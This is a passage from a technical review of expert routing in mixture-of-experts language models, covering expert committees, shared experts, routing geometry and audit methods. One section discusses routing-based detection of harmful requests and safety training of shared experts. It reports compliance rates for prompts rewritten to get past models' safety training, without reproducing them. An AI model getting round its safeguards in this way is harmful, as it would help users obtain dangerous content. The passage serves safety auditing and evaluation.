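An audit at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation, offers a rough comparison over a wider range of tokens. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, recorded the routing of audio, video and text in Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B on videos about 13 topics. The audited part of the model has 48 layers of 128 routed experts, like Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they mention no shared experts in it. Its routing entropy peaked at 3.97 nats in layer 5 and fell to 3.12 by layer 47. An even spread over $n$ experts has an entropy of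 $\ln n$ nats, so these values correspond to about 53 and 23 equally used experts. In the committee survey, only about 8 to 15 of Qwen3's 128 experts were active in a typical layer. Sound and images would widen the spread in any case, so the last-token reading can't explain the whole difference.

Expert numbers in routing records are easy to misread across layers, because expert 7 in layer 3 and expert 7 in layer 40 are different networks. In the same audit, ElKady and colleagues infer a stable pathway for audio from the finding that 18 of the 20 leading audio experts in layers 1 to 28 are also among the leading 20 in layers 29 to 48. These matching numbers can't show that the same experts handle audio throughout.

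### Masking the committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues examined whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on its committee. They set the committee's weights to zero in one layer at a time, rescaled the remaining weights, and tested the model on MMLU.

| Masked layer | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

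The correct rate was between 0.03 and 0.19 across all 11 layers that were masked. The study concludes that the committee is functionally important, but it lists as a limitation that it did not also mask random experts or other experts with equally high gate mass. Without such a control, the test can't show that committee members matter more than other active experts. That can't be assumed, because routing statistics failed to predict the effects of removing experts at single tokens in the same model.

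The drops are also suspiciously large. The committee in layer 10 is a single expert out of 64, and masking it lowered the model's score by 30 percentage points. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, removing both of this model's super experts lowered its score by less than 9 points on a different set of tasks. One of those super experts, expert 54 in layer 3, is not in that layer's committee, which makes sense because super experts act mainly on the first token and the committee comes from the last token.

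Rescaling the weights may have caused part of the damage, as it did in the earlier removal experiment on this model. Wang, Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they rescaled over all the remaining experts or only the selected ones. Rescaling over only the selected ones could make the routed output several times too large.

With layer 26 masked, the model answered 62 per cent of the questions but got only 3 per cent of all the questions right, so about one answer in 20 was correct. If it had simply lost its knowledge and guessed among the four options, about a quarter of its answers would have been correct. Even choosing the same letter every time should do better than one in 20. The scoring may have counted malformed answers as wrong, in which case the test partly measures whether the model can still follow the answer format.

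### The shared experts beside the committee

Even an accurate committee share would describe only the routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If those experts together supplied 13 per cent of the layer's expert output, as in one of the earlier hypothetical cases, a committee with 70 per cent of the gate mass would supply about 9 per cent of the layer's expert output.

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) go even further in *MoE Lens*. They argue that in DeepSeekMoE 16B, which also has two shared experts, the routed expert with the highest weight nearly reproduces the combined output of all six active routed experts. They set the shared experts aside because they assume, without testing it, that these capture common knowledge.

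One of their measures is load by domain, the share of a domain's tokens that the router sends to each expert. They computed it for English text, French questions and school mathematics. A few experts received far more than the 9.4 per cent expected from even routing, but most did not.

To measure contributions, they compared two vectors at each layer. Both contain the token's vector $u$ from before the experts ran. One adds the output $a$ of the top routed expert, and the other adds the combined output $b$ of all six. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was as high as 0.95 in some layers. But $u$ appears on both sides, and it can dominate the comparison. If $u$ has length 10, and $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to $u$ and to each other, then

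$$\cos(u+a,\,u+b)=\frac{100}{101}\approx 0.99$$

The two expert outputs in this example have nothing in common. A comparison of $a$ with $b$ alone would be more informative.

Chaudhari and colleagues also applied the logit lens to these vectors. The logit lens uses the model's final output matrix to convert a vector from the middle of the model into next-token predictions. The two vectors gave nearly the same predictions, but $u$ can produce this agreement too.

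Their perplexity test avoids that problem. When they reduced the number of active routed experts from six to one, perplexity rose by only 5 per cent. (The graph shows the logarithm of perplexity. If the 5 per cent refers to the logarithm, a log perplexity of 2 would rise to 2.1, and perplexity itself by about 10 per cent.) They changed only the number of routed experts, so the two shared experts presumably kept running. The reduced model would then have used three of its usual eight experts per token, although the paper's subtitle is "An Expert Is All You Need". The fact-recall experiment on Qwen1.5-MoE, in which the top routed expert was useless without the shared one, suggests that the shared experts could matter a great deal to this result.

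Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, did count the shared experts. They surveyed 13 released models, and they scored individual hidden units instead of gate weights. For a unit in expert $i$, the score is roughly

$$g_i\,a\,(d\cdot w_y)$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation, $d$ is the vector that it adds to the layer's output when active, and $w_y$ is the vector with which the model scores the output token $y$. The product estimates how much the unit directly raises the score of that token. For shared experts, they set $g_i$ to 1. They called a unit key if it was in the top 0.1 per cent of its layer for any token of the model's answer. An expert was key to a task if it contained a key unit in at least 60 per cent of the samples.

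They then looked for experts that were key to all of three tasks: school mathematics, programming and MMLU.

| Model | Shared experts, as a part of all experts | Experts key to all three tasks | Shared experts among those key experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 3.0% | 3.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 6.3% | 6.0% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0% | 3.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 3.0% | 5.8% | 52.0% |
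| Qwen3-Next | 0.2% | 0.4% | 49.0% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 1,716 experts in its MoE layers, so its percentages correspond to 57 key experts, made up of all 52 shared experts and five routed ones. The committees that Wang, Xu and colleagues found in the same model contain 61 routed experts. The two surveys used different tasks and tokens, so their counts are not directly comparable. But by the key-expert count, the common core of DeepSeek-V2-Lite consists almost entirely of shared experts, which routing records do not include.

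In every model with shared experts, the ten experts most often key on MMLU were all shared. Ying and colleagues conclude that shared experts concentrate the work, while models with only routed experts, such as gpt-oss, spread it across more experts. They suggest that this concentration could reduce the benefit of having many different experts.

The method favours shared experts in some respects. An expert is counted if just one of its units scores high at a single token, and a shared expert runs on every token, so it has more chances to be counted. Fixing the shared expert's weight at 1 is correct for the DeepSeek models but leaves out the shared gate in Qwen1.5-MoE, so that model's figure may be too high. The score also omits effects that pass through later layers.

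When Ying and colleagues checked their scores, masking high-scoring units lowered accuracy on two benchmarks much more than masking random units did. They attribute this result to gpt-oss, but the graph's caption names a dense Llama model. Neither model has shared experts, so the result supports the scoring method in general but doesn't test shared experts directly. The very large increases in loss when shared experts are switched off in purpose-trained models are better evidence about shared experts.

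### What a small expert responds to

Surveys that look for experts on subjects such as law or chemistry have mostly found few. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that such experts are rare because each expert serves a collection of narrow, unrelated topics. One expert they describe responds to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". They call this the superposed specialisation hypothesis. The alternative is that each expert's topics are related and together form a recognisable domain such as medicine.

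Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so several topics have to share an expert under either hypothesis. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why a router might group unrelated topics. Topics that rarely occur together seldom compete for an expert's hidden units, so they interfere less. Load balancing may also separate related topics. If a training batch contains mostly medical text, the router has to spread medical tokens over all the experts to equalize their loads. This second effect should be weaker in models such as Qwen3, which balance loads over very large batches.

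To test the hypothesis, they used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a token's vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary, and each direction, or feature, ideally has one meaning. The connection to routing is direct. If $z_{f,t}$ is the strength of feature $f$ at token $t$ and $d_f$ is its direction, then, apart from a constant and the reconstruction error, the router's score for expert $i$ before the softmax is

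$$e_i\cdot u_t \approx \sum_f z_{f,t}\,(e_i\cdot d_f)$$

Any feature whose direction aligns with the router's vector $e_i$ raises the score, so the features that raise it need not be related in meaning.

Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predict each expert's selection, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had a single domain, its features should fall into one cluster. They fell into 10.8 clusters on average in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. If the clusters were equally large, 20 random features would occupy about 16.6 of them, and fewer if they were not. Experts are therefore far from having a single domain, though their features may be somewhat more related than a random selection. The analysis assigned each feature to only one expert, so it may have split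 some related features between experts.

Their method for describing experts, also called RouterInterp, follows from the hypothesis. For each expert, it selects 45 features with a strong estimated effect on routing. For each feature, it collects some passages in which the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the router doesn't select the expert. A language model then writes a description of the expert from these contrasts. To score the description, another language model uses it to predict whether the expert runs in each of 100 new passages. The expert runs in 15 of them.

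| Method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Ranking passages by the expert's effect on the token's vector | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always predicting that the expert runs | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp gives the best descriptions in this test, but they are still rough. In one configuration on gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions flagged passages correctly only 47 per cent of the time and missed 36 per cent of the real cases. The features predicted that model's routing with an F1 of 0.73, which means the language model loses much of the information when it turns them into words.

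The test also covers only when an expert runs, which favours methods that describe the router. The second method in the table selects passages by gate weight times the length of the expert's output, so it comes closer to describing what the expert contributes. Its lower score doesn't mean it is worse at describing that contribution.

Neither gpt-oss-20b nor OLMoE has shared experts, and Lasy and colleagues leave models that do to future work. If shared experts handle common processing, the routed experts might become narrower, but nobody has shown this with their method. Splitting experts into smaller ones could also reduce the mixture in each. Lasy and colleagues mention a model with far more experts whose routing is easier to interpret. But the usual fine-grained layer has only 64 to 256 routed experts, compared with the 32,768 features in their OLMoE dictionary. Lasy and colleagues suggest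 instead studying sets of experts or paths through the layers, which far outnumber single experts.

The hypothesis means that a label such as "the Spanish expert" can be accurate but incomplete. An expert may run unusually often on Spanish text even though Spanish makes up only a small part of the text it processes. Blocking that expert could then affect the model's output on subjects the auditor never tested.

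### Similar vectors get similar routing

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain these patterns by the geometry of the token vectors. The router is a linear map, so it can't give very different scores to nearly identical vectors. If $R$ is the matrix whose rows are the router's vectors $e_i$, then for any two tokens $s$ and $t$

$$\lVert R u_s - R u_t\rVert \le \lVert R\rVert\,\lVert u_s-u_t\rVert$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $R$ can stretch a vector. They prove a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which real token vectors vary most. In their view, experts seem to specialise because the model has already placed similar inputs close together, and the router merely reflects this arrangement.

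The inequality works in only one direction. Vectors that are far apart can still get the same scores, as tokens P and Q did in the toy layer. The paper's abstract calls similarity of vectors both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but its measurements on five models support only sufficiency, because nearby vectors always had similar scores and distant ones sometimes did too. The models in the paper that have shared experts include DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, which has the same architecture.

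They also prove a result about load balancing that matters for shared experts. Suppose that every token's vector consists of a common part $\mu$ and an individual part $\xi_t$ that averages to zero:

$$u_t = \mu + \xi_t$$

When the router's scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear. The individual parts then cancel in the average over tokens, so expert $i$ has an average softmax score of about

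$$\frac{1}{N_r}+\frac{1}{N_r}\left(e_i\cdot\mu-\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_r} e_j\cdot\mu\right)$$

A loss that penalizes unequal averages is lowest when $e_i\cdot\mu$ is the same for every expert. The common part then adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect which experts run. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call such a direction "invisible to routing".

A shared expert still receives $\mu$ in full. Load balancing thus tends to make the router less sensitive to the content that all tokens have in common, which is the content designers hoped shared experts would process. The effect should be only partial, because the balancing loss competes with the main training objective. In gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose developers used such a loss, the router responded less to the strongest common direction than to the next strongest ones. Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which use other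 balancing methods, showed no such pattern, but their developers also used a different optimiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

This result is compatible with the explanation of the standing committee if the exam format is what all the questions have in common that leads the router to the same experts. Training pushes the router to ignore what tokens have in common across ordinary training batches, but few of those batches would consist entirely of multiple-choice questions. A direction common to MMLU prompts could therefore still determine the routing.

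The way a text is written can change its routing considerably, even when the subject is the same. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60 per cent of their most-used experts. The overlap was about the same for solutions to different problems written by the same model, and much higher for repeated solutions to the same problem written by the same model. An auditor who compares experts for two subjects should therefore draw both samples from similar sources, because otherwise the difference may reflect who wrote the texts.

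## Using routing to detect harmful requests and locate refusals

An auditor can use routing to flag harmful requests without knowing what any expert does. If harmful requests produce different expert loads from harmless ones, a classifier can learn the difference from labelled examples. This works well even in models with shared experts, but it only gives evidence of whether a request is harmful. The model's decision to answer or refuse is much harder to find in the routing record.

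### Classifying requests by processor activity

*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for a company that has to let a regulator check how people use its model but doesn't want to hand over their conversations. For each request, the company releases only the number of processor threads that each expert used while the model read the prompt. A thread is a small unit of work on a graphics processor (GPU), and an expert launches more of them when it receives more tokens. When thread counts were plotted against token counts for 4,923 expert calls on OLMoE, all the points lay along a straight line, so thread counts can stand in for loads. They don't include gate weights, token order, or anything from after the model starts to answer.

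The system, called RouteScan, divides each count by the total for its layer, which gives each expert's share of the load and removes most of the effect of prompt length. It also computes four summary numbers for each layer, which measure how many experts the prompt used and how evenly it used them. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 26 MoE layers with 64 routed experts each, so this gives 1,768 numbers per request. RouteScan keeps the numbers that consistently separate harmful from harmless prompts across several training benchmarks. A linear classifier then multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a risk score.

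Lv and colleagues trained the classifier on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on one that they had held out. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

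Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the result for each held-out benchmark on two types of GPU.

| Model | Shared experts | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | CatHarmfulQA | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | yes | 0.998, 0.999 | 0.976, 0.983 | 0.980, 0.982 | 0.987, 0.993 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | yes | 0.989, 0.964 | 0.971, 0.980 | 0.951, 0.950 | 0.982, 0.981 |
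| OLMoE | no | 0.991, 0.999 | 0.967, 0.984 | 0.919, 0.934 | 0.985, 0.991 |
| gpt-oss-20b | no | 0.996, 0.998 | 0.983, 0.986 | 0.928, 0.927 | 0.988, 0.988 |

The two models with shared experts did no worse than the two without, and did better on CatHarmfulQA, the hardest benchmark. So a routing record can still be useful for classifying requests when a model has shared experts. The comparison doesn't show that shared experts help detection, because the four models also differ in their training data, depth and number of experts.

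A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. With a fixed threshold, accuracy ranged from 85 to 98 per cent on test sets in which about half the prompts were harmful. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, and one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,990, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Such a detector's scores could help a regulator decide what to examine first or compare two services' traffic, but they couldn't justify action against an individual user.

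### The shared experts' missing activity

Lv and colleagues don't mention shared experts, and their equation for an MoE layer includes only routed ones. Their thread counts probably leave out the shared experts, but including them would hardly matter. A shared expert's load always equals the number of tokens, so in a layer with $S$ shared experts of the same size as the routed ones, each would have a constant share of

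$$\frac{1}{K_r+S}$$

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each shared expert's share would be 1/8 for every prompt. The routed experts' shares would all shrink to three quarters of their previous size, which a linear classifier can offset with larger weights. Qwen1.5-MoE's wider shared expert would have a larger share, but it would also be the same for every prompt.

The classifier therefore got its information from the routed experts, even though the shared experts do a quarter to a half of the expert computation in these two models. This is possible because the router receives the same token vectors as the shared experts.

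### Harmful requests and alarming words

Lv and colleagues made harmless prompts for comparison by replacing the malicious words in harmful prompts with safe ones and keeping the rest of the phrasing. The classifier therefore can't succeed by learning that harmful prompts tend to be phrased as instructions. But the prompts in each pair differ in vocabulary as well as harmfulness, and we can't tell from the test which difference the classifier detects. Holding out a benchmark doesn't solve this, because the harmless prompts in every benchmark came from the same kind of word replacement.

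Routing can reveal individual words in a model's input. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained decoders to recover text from the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected in its 24 layers. A small network identified a token from its expert selections 63.1 per cent of the time. A larger decoder, which used the selections for a sequence of 32 tokens, identified 91.2 per cent of tokens correctly. Ye and colleagues found that token identity lies mostly in directions that a given layer's router doesn't respond to. Both results may hold because the decoders combined the selections from all layers, and each layer may add a little information about the token.

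RouteScan uses much less information because it adds up expert selections across all the tokens in a prompt. In a 20-token prompt to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each layer makes 120 expert selections, and one replaced token directly accounts for six of them, though it can also alter the routing of later tokens through attention. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct medical prompts from the totals and recovered no exact names, dates or conditions. However, a classifier might still detect alarming vocabulary without reconstructing a sentence. The totals do contain some information about topic. In the same researchers' privacy test, a classifier distinguished prompts about cancer from others with an AUROC of 0.746, even in types of scenario it hadn't been trained on.

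Similar classifiers have learned superficial cues in dense models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states (the token vectors inside a model) of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were at least 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. A simple statistical model that counted words and short phrases exceeded 95 per cent on most of the same datasets, so the task didn't require deeper information about harm.

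Wang, Wei and colleagues identified two cues, the first of which was phrasing. When they replaced a prompt's harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread", the classifiers still labelled most of the prompts harmful. Accuracy fell to between 8 and 37 per cent, then largely recovered when they rephrased the same harmless content. RouteScan should be less vulnerable to this cue because it is trained on harmless prompts of this kind.

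The second cue was alarming vocabulary. The classifiers wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". RouteScan's training data don't prevent this error and may encourage it, because the alarming words appear only in the harmful half of each pair. Lv and colleagues didn't test RouteScan on harmless prompts with alarming words or compare it with a classifier that reads only the text. The high AUROCs therefore show that routing can separate the two sets of prompts, but it may be separating them by vocabulary rather than harm.

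A further test on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a related weakness. Lv and colleagues trained RouteScan on harmful requests, some stated plainly and others rewritten in one style to get past a model's safety training, then tested it on requests rewritten in two other styles. The AUROC was between 0.954 and 1.000. But the harmless prompts weren't rewritten in these styles, so RouteScan could have scored well by detecting unusual phrasing. A stricter test would apply the same rewriting to harmless requests.

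The distinction doesn't matter for some purposes. A regulator who wants a rough estimate of how many prompts discuss weapons may be satisfied with a classifier that responds to topic. For models that process images and text, *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) feeds the unchanged routing pattern to a detector and uses the output to choose which prompt asks the model to review its answer. Such a detector can be useful if it predicts errors, whatever the reason routing correlates with them.

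### The model's decision to refuse

The labels used by Lv and colleagues describe only requests, although they say their system detects harmful behaviour. In the test with rewritten prompts, the positive training examples included plainly harmful requests, however the model responded to them, and rewritten requests that had produced an unsafe answer. Both kinds had the same label, which gave the classifier no training signal about whether the model would comply.

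RouteScan also stops collecting data before the model generates its answer. Routing can change considerably once the answer begins, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found when gpt-oss-20b answered an exam question. A score from the prompt alone might still predict a refusal, but testing this would require comparing harmful requests that a model refused with ones that it answered.

Research on dense models suggests that detecting a harmful request and detecting a refusal are different tasks. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that hidden states at the end of an instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the formatting tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. The two groupings don't always match. If MoE models work similarly, adding up routing over the whole prompt would mostly capture the request, because formatting tokens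 are a small part of the total. An auditor interested in refusals would have to record routing at those tokens separately.

Attempts to locate harmful behaviour in a few routed experts have also had limited success. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) compared ten harmful prompts with ten harmless ones. Mixtral spread both groups over many of its 256 routed experts, and the average patterns were similar. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how strongly small changes in each expert would affect the model's output, was concentrated on far fewer experts. So a model's output isn't necessarily most sensitive to the experts it uses most. The sample is very small, and a classifier might still distinguish the two groups by combining many small differences. But the result doesn't support the idea that a small, fixed set of experts explains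 harmful behaviour.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that refusal signals inside gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE differ from those in their routing, although gpt-oss-20b is a partial exception. None of these models has shared experts, so shared experts can't explain the mismatch. Some of the mismatch may come from the choice of statistic, because the routing comparison counted only the top expert for each token.

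### Safety training in the shared experts

Developers can change how often a model refuses without altering its router or its routed experts. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) attached small trainable matrices to the shared experts of four models and froze everything else. They trained the matrices on about 41,000 pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt, so that each model became more likely to produce the safer response. The matrices contain at most 0.25 per cent as many parameters as the full model.

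They then measured how often each model complied with 720 plainly harmful requests and with 720 prompts from collections designed to test refusals, many of them written to get past safety training.

| Model | Plainly harmful, before | After | Harder prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 15.6% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 61.3% | 8.5% | 70.1% | 46.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 33.8% |
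| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 1.1% | 31.9% | 24.0% |

The average score on five general benchmarks fell by less than one point in every model. Another language model judged whether each response complied. When it judged the responses twice, its labels agreed 98.1 per cent of the time, which shows consistency but not accuracy.

DeepSeekMoE 16B is the important case for an auditor. Its two versions have identical routers, but one complied with 61.3 per cent of the plainly harmful requests and the other with 8.5 per cent. In the first MoE layer, both versions must produce the same routing record for a given prompt, because the training changed nothing before that layer's shared experts. The records of later layers can differ, because the retrained shared experts alter the vectors that those layers' routers receive.

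Meng and colleagues don't compare the routing records of the two DeepSeekMoE versions, but other measurements suggest that a routing classifier that detects harmful requests could easily give both versions similar scores. The model's hidden states before and after safety training had a similarity of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Linear classifiers trained on hidden states distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with more than 96 per cent accuracy in every layer of all four models, and safety training changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 per cent. Harmful requests were therefore about as easy to detect from the hidden states after training as before, even though DeepSeekMoE's compliance fell by more than 50 percentage points.

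Success in training the shared experts shows that changes there can affect whether the models refuse, but it doesn't prove that the models' original refusals depended on those experts. To test whether the location matters, Meng and colleagues also trained selected routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE. With about the same number of trained parameters, this reduced compliance with plainly harmful requests only from 27.5 to 22.2 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent for a variant of their shared-expert method. Training four to five times as many parameters in the routed experts reduced it to 18.8 per cent, and training both kinds of expert reduced it to 8.2 per cent. Training the shared experts also reduced compliance more under a different training method, to 11.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the routed experts.

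The shared expert has an advantage in this comparison because it runs on every token, so the same number of trained parameters has more chances to affect the answer. The routed experts also receive a weaker training signal. The comparison is good evidence that the shared expert is an efficient place to add safety training, but it provides little evidence about how Qwen's original training divided the work between the shared and routed experts.

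Meng and colleagues looked for existing safety-related processing by identifying hidden units that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The proportion of such units in the shared experts was 0.63 to 0.89 times that in the routed experts. However, they counted a unit only if its difference was unusually large compared with other units in the same expert. Such a threshold selects a few per cent of the units in almost any expert, so similar proportions are weak evidence that the two kinds of expert are equally involved in safety. The measure can also select units that respond to a prompt's topic but play no part in refusing.

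The way shared and routed experts divide safety-related processing probably varies between models. In a stress test that disabled some safety-related units in Qwen3.5's routed experts, the model with retrained shared experts complied with 13.2 per cent of plainly harmful requests, while the original complied with 5.9 per cent. Meng and colleagues suspect that most of Qwen3.5's safety-related processing happens in its routed experts and that the training disturbed it. Qwen3.5's shared expert may also be too small to compensate when routed experts fail, since it has 512 hidden units, about a tenth as many as Qwen1.5-MoE's.

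## What an auditor must measure besides routing

The safety training that made DeepSeekMoE 16B refuse more requests changed only its shared experts, so an auditor would have to examine those experts to find the change. The measurements that can do this require different levels of access to the model. From least to most access, they require its documentation, its logs, its activations, or the ability to change its computation while it runs.

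### What the documentation settles

A model's configuration file gives the number and width of its shared and routed experts, the number of routed experts active per token, and usually which layers are dense. An auditor can use these figures to calculate what fraction of the active expert computation the shared experts do. The fraction is 25 per cent in DeepSeekMoE 16B and 50 per cent in Qwen1.5-MoE, but it can be much lower. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, all with 512 hidden units (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*). Eight routed experts run per token, so the shared expert does a ninth of this computation, or about 11 per cent.

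Two other settings determine how strongly the routed part enters the layer. One rescales the selected gate weights to sum to one, and the other multiplies the whole routed output by a constant $\lambda$. If the weights sum to $S$, the earlier example with two shared experts and outputs of equal length and direction has a routed fraction of

$$\frac{\lambda S}{2+\lambda S}$$

With $S=1$, a constant of 2.5 raises this fraction from 33 to 56 per cent.

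The configuration is easy to read, and an auditor should take it from the model's own code because general descriptions can be wrong for a particular model. For example, *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one layer equation for four models, with gate weights that sum to one and no shared experts. But one of the four, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, was trained with gate weights that sum to less than one and, according to an appendix to the same paper, has two shared experts in every MoE layer. An auditor who also has activations can check on a few tokens whether the assumed components add up to the layer's actual output.

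### What fuller logs add

In a model such as Qwen1.5-MoE, the most important addition to the routing record is the shared expert's gate. It is one number per token at each of 24 layers, so it adds little to the work of logging. The auditor can compare its distribution across topics, or between requests the model answers and those it refuses. As with gate weights, a low value doesn't necessarily mean a small contribution, because the expert's output vector may have a large norm before the gate scales it.

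For the routed experts, auditors should calculate gate mass as well as load. In a blog post about training MoE models with 512 experts, Li, Jin and colleagues apply a common measure of imbalance, MaxVio, to both:

$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i x_i-\bar x}{\bar x}$$

In the standard MaxVio, $x_i$ is an expert's load, and in the gate-mass version it is the expert's gate mass. Suppose a layer runs experts A and B on half of the tokens, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and experts C and D on the other half, with weights of 0.5 each. All four have equal loads, so the standard MaxVio is zero. But A has 45 per cent of the gate mass and B has only 5 per cent. An equal share would be 25 per cent, so A's excess gives a gate-mass MaxVio of 0.8.

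Li, Jin and colleagues also describe under-specialisation, a failure that can go unnoticed when loads are balanced. Several experts respond to similar tokens and produce weak outputs, and the shared experts or the layer's input vector often dominate the result. In their models, which have about 50 billion parameters, early layers were more prone to this. That fits the random-routing tests on matched models, where shared experts made the choice of routed experts matter less in the early and middle layers.

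A small gap between the highest and lowest router scores among the selected experts is one sign of under-specialisation. With a softmax router, the gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two gate weights, so weights of 0.10 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.69. A small gap shows that the router had no strong preference among the experts it selected, but those experts may still do different things. For example, two experts that always run together with equal weights could each supply half of a necessary computation.

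### Experts that run together

To find such partners, the auditor counts how often each pair of experts runs on the same token and compares the result with chance. Multiplying the two experts' separate frequencies gives a baseline that is too high, because an expert that takes one of a token's six places leaves only five for the others. In a layer that selects 6 of 64 experts at random, a given pair runs together with probability

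$$\frac{6}{64}\times\frac{5}{63}\approx 0.0074$$

The product of the separate frequencies is $(6/64)^2$, or about 0.0088. An auditor who used it as the baseline would conclude that randomly selected experts avoid one another.

Experts' real loads are unequal, so shuffling the routing record gives a better baseline. A program picks two tokens, swaps one expert from each, and rejects the swap if it would assign the same expert to a token twice. After enough swaps, every expert still has its original load and every token has six different experts, but any tendency for particular experts to be chosen together is gone. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times gives a range for how often each of the 2,016 pairs would be chosen together by chance. About 100 pairs would fall outside a 95 per cent range by luck, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold or a second sample to confirm the result.

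A mixture of topics can also make unrelated experts look as if they work together. Suppose half of the sample is French, and experts A and B each run on 20 per cent of the French tokens, independently of each other, and never on the rest. Both run on 2 per cent of all tokens, twice the 1 per cent expected from their overall frequencies. Shuffling only among tokens from the same topic removes this effect.

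*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) uses a similar baseline for single experts, comparing the tokens an expert receives with those of a simulated expert that draws the same number at random from its layer. The auditor needs only the existing routing record to test either single experts or pairs. Even a strong preference for partners shows only that the router selects the experts together, not that their outputs depend on each other.

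### Dividing the layer's output

With access to activations, the auditor can measure the shared experts' output directly. Let $y$ be the combined output of all active experts, without the vector that the layer adds back, and let $y_p$ be the output of one part, with any gate weights already applied. The part's contribution share is

$$c_p=\frac{y_p\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

The shares sum to one because the parts sum to $y$. Suppose the shared experts output $(3,0)$ and the routed experts together output $(-1,2)$. The total is $(2,2)$, with a squared length of 8, so the shares are

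$$c_{\text{shared}}=\frac{3\times2+0\times2}{8}=0.75,\qquad c_{\text{routed}}=\frac{-1\times2+2\times2}{8}=0.25$$

Using the lengths alone, 3 and about 2.24, would give 0.57 and 0.43, but that calculation doesn't account for the routed output cancelling some of the shared output in the first coordinate.

A share can also be negative. If the routed output were $(-1,0)$, the total would be $(2,0)$ and the shares would be 1.5 and −0.5. The routed experts would then be pulling against the direction of the total, which might be a useful correction. If the two parts nearly cancel, the shares become huge. A routed output of $(-2.9,0)$ leaves a total of $(0.1,0)$ and gives shares of 30 and −29. For a set of tokens, it is therefore safer to sum the numerator and the denominator separately before dividing:

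$$C_p=\frac{\sum_t y_{p,t}\cdot y_t}{\sum_t\lVert y_t\rVert^2}$$

This version gives more weight to tokens with long outputs. The first token of a text can have extreme values in models with super experts, so an auditor should report it separately.

The shared experts' share may also be large because they add the same vector to every token. Suppose they output $(3,0)$ for every token, while the routed experts output $(-1,2)$ for half of the tokens and $(-1,-2)$ for the other half. The shared experts' share is 0.75 for every token, yet all the differences between tokens come from the routed experts. An auditor can detect this by subtracting each part's average output before calculating the shares. In the example, this reduces the shared experts' share to zero.

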